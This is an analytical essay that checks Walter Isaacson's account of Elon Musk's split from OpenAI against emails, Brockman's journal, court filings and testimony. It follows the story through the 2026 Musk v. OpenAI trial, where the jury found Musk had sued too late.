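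Brockman's journal was more useful to Musk's lawyers than any email. In the entry for November 6, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit. Elsewhere in the journal that year, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial, he valued his stake at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

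OpenAI argues that Brockman was weighing a demand he never accepted. In October, Musk had asked him and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time. Brockman worried that accepting and then changing course would be a lie, so they didn't accept. This is a good explanation of the remark about lying, but a weaker one of "morally bankrupt", since OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk sixteen months later.

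By then, though, Musk had left of his own accord, and OpenAI hadn't hidden the plan from him. Altman sent him the terms of the new structure in August 2018 and an advance copy of the announcement in March 2019. OpenAI says Musk's only comment on the announcement was to ask that it be explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. (How much he understood, and when, became important to the deadline for suing.)

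Brockman also wrote in the entry, "The true answer is that we want him out," which undermines the idea that everyone was trying to keep Musk. According to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he, Sutskever and Altman considered voting Musk off the board, but he and Sutskever felt this would be "wrong".

### Tesla and the resignation

Musk proposed the Tesla merger soon after the talks collapsed. OpenAI and the Times both date the proposal to late 2017, so the 2018 date Isaacson gives is when that discussion ended. OpenAI says Musk offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially, but the team didn't want to work at Tesla.

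The founders briefly considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. Musk agreed in mid-January 2018, according to OpenAI, but had changed his mind by the end of the month. On January 31 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI the previous June, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, adding that Tesla offered the only hope of competing with Google, and that even then the chance was small.

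Musk announced his departure to the staff on February 20. He seems to have left on better terms than the September emails suggest, though he was planning to compete. Zilis texted him that month to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI to "keep info flowing". Musk told her to remain "close and friendly" and said he would try to move three or four of OpenAI's people to Tesla.

Isaacson's explanation holds up for these last months. In November 2018, long before any lawsuit, Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to counter Google and had decided to try through Tesla. Isaacson reports that Musk wanted OpenAI inside Tesla, but leaves out that the others had already refused to give him majority ownership and initial control of it as a separate company. If Musk had got those terms, which he proposed in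 September 2017, he would probably have had no reason to leave in February 2018.

### How much Musk gave

Isaacson writes that Musk resented having "founded and funded OpenAI" and then being left out, but the TIME extract doesn't say how much he gave. Musk did pay for much of the early work, but his own figures vary widely. He gave the lowest figure under oath, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI gave its own figure in a blog post that Fortune (2024) summarised.

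| Date | Who gave the figure | Musk's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk, to Brockman | A $1 billion commitment, with Musk covering whatever others didn't |
| November 2017 | Musk, in Brockman's notes | 70% of the cash so far |
| October 2022 | Musk, to Altman | Almost all of the "seed" and "A" funding and most of the "B" round |
| March 2023 | Musk, on Twitter | About $100 million |
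| March 2024 | OpenAI | Less than $45 million, against more than $90 million from other donors |
| April 2026 | Musk, under oath | $38 million |

The 70% figure and OpenAI's figures could both be right if other donors gave more after 2017, when Musk was cutting back. Birchall had already withheld the usual quarterly $5 million in August 2017, while the founders were still negotiating, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. The $100 million figure is harder to defend. The $38 million is less than 4% of what Musk had promised to cover.

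When OpenAI's lawyer asked about money, Musk told the court that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. The lawyer rightly treated this as a dodge. But Altman had privately written to Musk in February 2023 that he didn't think "openai would have happened without you".

### The meeting at Twitter

Altman wrote that in the same month as the confrontation Isaacson describes. In the book, Musk summoned Altman to Twitter and asked him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He demanded to know how Altman could legally turn a charity funded by donations into a business that stood to earn a fortune. Altman said that the change was legal and that he held no shares and wasn't profiting from it. He offered Musk a stake, which Musk declined. "Instead," Isaacson writes, Musk "unleashed a barrage of attacks on OpenAI".

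Texts from four months earlier make this conversation very believable. In October 2022, Musk told Altman he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and gave the same defence as in Isaacson's scene: OpenAI had needed the capital, he had no equity, and Musk could still have the shares he had turned down when the for-profit arm began. Altman's claim to have no equity did not rule out other financial interests. At the trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with other companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion company Helion.

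Musk's refusal counts somewhat in his favour, because someone who only wanted a share of the profits would have taken the offer. But it is also consistent with wanting control, as he did in the 2017 talks, since a small holding would not have given him that.

Isaacson's order of events is doubtful again. Musk had been criticising OpenAI in public since at least September 2020, when he wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured it. On February 17, 2023, he tweeted that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft. Altman texted him the next day. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the messages. "You're my hero," Altman wrote, and he told Musk that the public attacks really hurt. Musk apologised for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Neither man mentions a meeting in this exchange.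 If they met later that month, the meeting can't have set off the attacks, because they had already started.

Musk kept pursuing the documents, and in May 2023 he arranged for his lawyer, Alex Spiro, to review papers on OpenAI's structure and Microsoft's rights at OpenAI's offices. He had already formed a competitor, xAI, on March 9.

Isaacson closes the episode with Altman's remarks on Kara Swisher's podcast, which Fortune (2023) covered that March. "He's a jerk," Altman said of Musk, adding that he wouldn't want Musk's style for himself, "but I think he does really care" about how the future goes for humanity. Altman had reasons to be diplomatic that spring, and on February 9 he had asked in a message whether he should tweet something nice about Musk. But he probably meant both the criticism and the praise, since calling Musk a jerk in public was unlikely to placate him.

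## How was the story used in Musk v. OpenAI?

Musk sued Altman in a San Francisco state court on February 29, 2024, less than a year after Altman called him a jerk on Swisher's podcast. In his first *Complaint* (2024), Musk accused Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies of breaking a "Founding Agreement". Under it, he said, OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. His lawyers pieced this agreement together from OpenAI's articles of incorporation and from emails, including Musk's own "Agree on all". They asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research and to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence.

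Musk withdrew the case a few months later without giving a reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI over for-profit shift* (2024). On August 5 he filed a broader one in federal court, with fifteen counts, including fraud and racketeering, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. In March 2025 the court refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, and that May it cut back Musk's claims, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. By the time of the trial, he was suing OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding the breach.

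Reports of how much money Musk sought range from $134 billion to more than $150 billion. He said it should go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, to end the company's for-profit status.

### The quarrel with Page in the two complaints

The first complaint follows Isaacson's story closely, from Hassabis's warning to the attempt to stop the DeepMind sale, and it gives the same year, 2013, for the quarrel with Page. It puts several phrases in quotation marks without giving a source, and it doesn't name Isaacson. Musk could have supplied most of these phrases himself, since they are things he or Page supposedly said. But one quotation, that he began "hosting his own series of dinner discussions", is in the third person, so it must come from someone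 else's writing about him. Isaacson is the most likely source, because he describes the same dinners and gives them the same two aims, countering Google and making AI safer.

If the lawyers did copy from Isaacson, the quotation marks make the story look better supported than it is. Isaacson seems to have got most of it from Musk, so Musk would be citing himself. In that case, the doubtful date of 2013 also went from the book into a court filing less than six months after the book came out.

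The complaint is more useful where the lawyers drew on correspondence. They say that Altman approached Musk in March 2015 about drafting an open letter to the US government on AI. In April, Hassabis wrote to Musk that he had heard from several people about a letter asking the president to regulate AI. Musk defended regulation, arguing that if an AI caused great harm without oversight, the public might demand a ban on research. Five days after first writing, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the DeepMind safety board. Musk concluded that the board was a façade to slow regulation. The timing is suggestive, but DeepMind's founders had demanded the board when they sold the company, long before the letter came up.

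These messages also conflict with the book's order of events. Isaacson writes that Musk turned to Altman after Obama disappointed him in May 2015, but by then Musk and Altman had been working on the letter for about two months.

Musk's second *Complaint* (2024) leaves his quarrel with Page out of its passage on the DeepMind sale. It says Musk opposed the sale because he disliked closed technology and feared what a giant private company would do with AGI. His lawyers mention that SpaceX holds almost no patents and that Tesla lets others use its patents. Musk had changed law firms, and the new lawyers were mainly accusing Altman of fraud. They called the case "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed", and perhaps they thought Page would distract from that.

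### What Musk told the jury

Musk returned to the Page story when he testified as the first witness on April 28, 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he said. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) has the fullest quotation. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said he told Page that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist. He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and concluded it would be an open-source nonprofit.

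Musk spoke in a monotone for most of the day, according to Courthouse News, and was most animated when he talked about Page. The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* described his telling of the story as so muddled that the reporter might have missed the point if she hadn't already known it. She took him to be describing a conversation at Page's home. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) placed it at a meeting in 2015.

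| Version | Date and place of the argument | Page's view | What Musk does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaacson's book, September 2023 | 2013, at a birthday party in Napa Valley | A conscious machine would be worth as much as a human | Tries to stop the DeepMind sale |
| First complaint, February 2024 | 2013, no place given | Replacing humans would be "the next stage of evolution" | Tries to stop the DeepMind sale |
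| Testimony, April 2026 | 2015 (Roytburg); Page's home (The Ringer) | AI would bring utopia, and human extinction would be fine if AI survived | Starts OpenAI |

Page comes across much worse in the testimony than in the book, where he at least argues for the value of conscious machines. Roytburg reports that Musk also told the jury Page had predicted an AI utopia, but in the reported testimony Page gives no reason for thinking that human extinction would be fine. Page may have said something like that, since he sounds almost as blunt in the New York Times' account of the Napa party. Still, the reported testimony reduces a long philosophical disagreement to a rosy prediction and a shocking remark, and Page wasn't there to explain either.

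The quarrel's supposed effect also changed. In accounts from 2023 and early 2024, it led Musk to try to keep Google from buying DeepMind, while in 2026 it was the reason OpenAI exists. The later date for the quarrel, July 2015, fits better with what other guests remember, but it doesn't help Musk much, because he had already accepted Altman's plan for the laboratory in June.

Musk's own complaints also credit Altman with proposing OpenAI. "Mr. Altman had an idea," his lawyers wrote in the first, and the second described Altman wooing a noncommittal Musk. Yet Musk told the jury, "I came up with the idea, the name". He might have meant the general idea of a counterweight to Google. But the two versions served different purposes. The first supported the claim that Altman fraudulently lured Musk in, while the second gave Musk more authority, as the founder who had the idea, to say what the charity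 was for.

That was also the story's main use at the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had sold the Picassos. The comparison required jurors to believe that Musk had given his money to a nonprofit and cared that it stayed one. The quarrel with Page gave him a reason to care, which was safety. Musk reinforced the claim that he cared by renouncing any personal damages, as The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way”* reports.

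The story is weak evidence of a broken promise, though, because even if every detail is true, it shows only why Musk gave the money, not what conditions OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's lawyers argued that there were no conditions. The articles of incorporation are much stronger evidence for Musk because they dedicate OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes.

### How OpenAI's lawyer answered

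"We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way at OpenAI," said William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, in his opening statement. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt argued Musk cared at least as much about profiting from AGI as anyone at OpenAI did, and implied that Musk's fears grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt didn't try to persuade the jury that AI was safe or that Page had been right.

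This was a shrewd choice because it is compatible with the Page story. A man horrified by the thought of Page controlling AGI may conclude that nobody should control it, or that he should control it himself. Altman made the first argument against Musk when he testified on May 12. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. This is more or less Musk's complaint about Page, and the 2017 emails suggest that Altman's co-founders really did worry about Musk in the same way.

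Musk's own companies gave Savitt more material:

- **xAI is a business.** Musk testified that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. Reuters reports that when Savitt asked why xAI wasn't a charity, he replied that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial".
- **Musk wanted control of Tesla's robots.** Savitt read out a remark from a call with analysts, in which Musk worried that he might build an "enormous AI-enabled robot army" and then be ousted. Musk told the court that if his company built the robots, he could make sure they were safe, as The Ringer reports.
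- **xAI's safety record came in.** Musk tried to keep it out and lost, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

When Molo wanted an expert to testify about the risk of extinction, the judge limited the testimony and remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite these risks.

All of this damages Musk's claim to be a disinterested guardian of safety in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about his motives in 2015. He started xAI eight years after OpenAI, and he may have believed in the nonprofit at first and changed his mind when he saw how much computing power would cost.

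### The meeting with Obama

Musk told the jury he met President Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI". Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety, then reminded the jurors that Musk had been in the Oval Office since. In their questionnaires, several jurors had named Musk's work for the Trump administration as what they most disliked about him.

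Isaacson's account doesn't settle Savitt's question, because he quotes only Musk on the meeting. The first complaint adds no independent evidence, and Axios and The Ringer, which both covered the cross-examination, quote nobody from Obama's side. The claim that Musk and Obama talked about AI therefore still seems to depend on Musk's word.

Musk is probably telling the truth about discussing AI with Obama, though, given the letter. If the complaint reports Hassabis's message accurately, Hassabis, a rival of Musk's, had heard in April 2015 that Musk wanted the president to regulate AI. Altman's email of June 24 also mentions the letter. It would be surprising if Musk had met Obama during this effort and not brought it up. But none of this shows that AI was the purpose of the visit, or that Obama "got it", as Musk told Isaacson. Musk runs a rocket company that works for NASA and a carmaker affected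 by federal policy, so he and Obama had other things to discuss.

### The book in the press

Journalists treated the Page story as familiar. Axios called it "oft-told" and The Ringer called it "existing lore". TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* noted that Musk had told it before, including in Isaacson's biography, but was now telling it under oath for the first time. It also cautioned that Page hadn't commented and that everything Musk said was in service of a lawsuit. The oath makes the story somewhat more credible, because Musk risked a perjury charge if he lied. But the story is still one man's memory of a conversation at least a decade old, and his repeating it doesn't corroborate it.

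Before the trial, Isaacson told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that Musk went into "demon mode" whenever he talked about feeling betrayed by Altman, according to Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'*. Isaacson thought the feud was too personal to settle for money. His account suggests that the anger was real, since he saw Musk's face first-hand. It doesn't favour either side, because Musk could have been this angry about a stolen charity or about losing a power struggle.

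The Ringer took its background on DeepMind from Mallaby's newer history. None of these reports describes Isaacson's book as an exhibit or Isaacson as a witness.

### The verdict

The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft.

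Each claim had its own cut-off date, which The American Bazaar gives as August 5, 2021, for the first count, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third. The first two dates are exactly three and two years before Musk filed in federal court. OpenAI set out to show that any harm he was suing over had happened before the cut-off dates.

Musk had tried to get around the deadline by describing three phases. At first he trusted OpenAI completely, then he suspected that its leaders might be stealing a charity, and finally he concluded that they had. He dated the suspicion to roughly 2017 to 2022, which would put his certainty within the deadline. When OpenAI's lawyers asked why he hadn't sued over Microsoft's involvement in 2019, he said that "someone might steal your car" is different from someone having stolen it. The distinction is fair, but it meant admitting to five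 years of suspicion. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations. The article suggests that the argument about Musk wanting control persuaded them, but the verdict form doesn't show this. A juror could have voted for OpenAI while believing the story about Page and thinking that Altman had betrayed Musk in 2019, or while thinking that Musk had made it all up. The judge was also talking about the deadline when she said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

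The verdict counts against Musk's claim that he understood what had happened only in late 2022 or 2023. Musk may well have been furious in the February 2023 confrontation with Altman that Isaacson describes, but by then he had known about the for-profit arm for years.

Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought such findings can very rarely be appealed, because the deadline is usually a clear rule. There seems to have been no decision on an appeal by early December 2026. If Musk won a new trial, the jurors would have to decide what Altman promised him and whether Altman broke that promise, but they could do so without settling what Page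 said.
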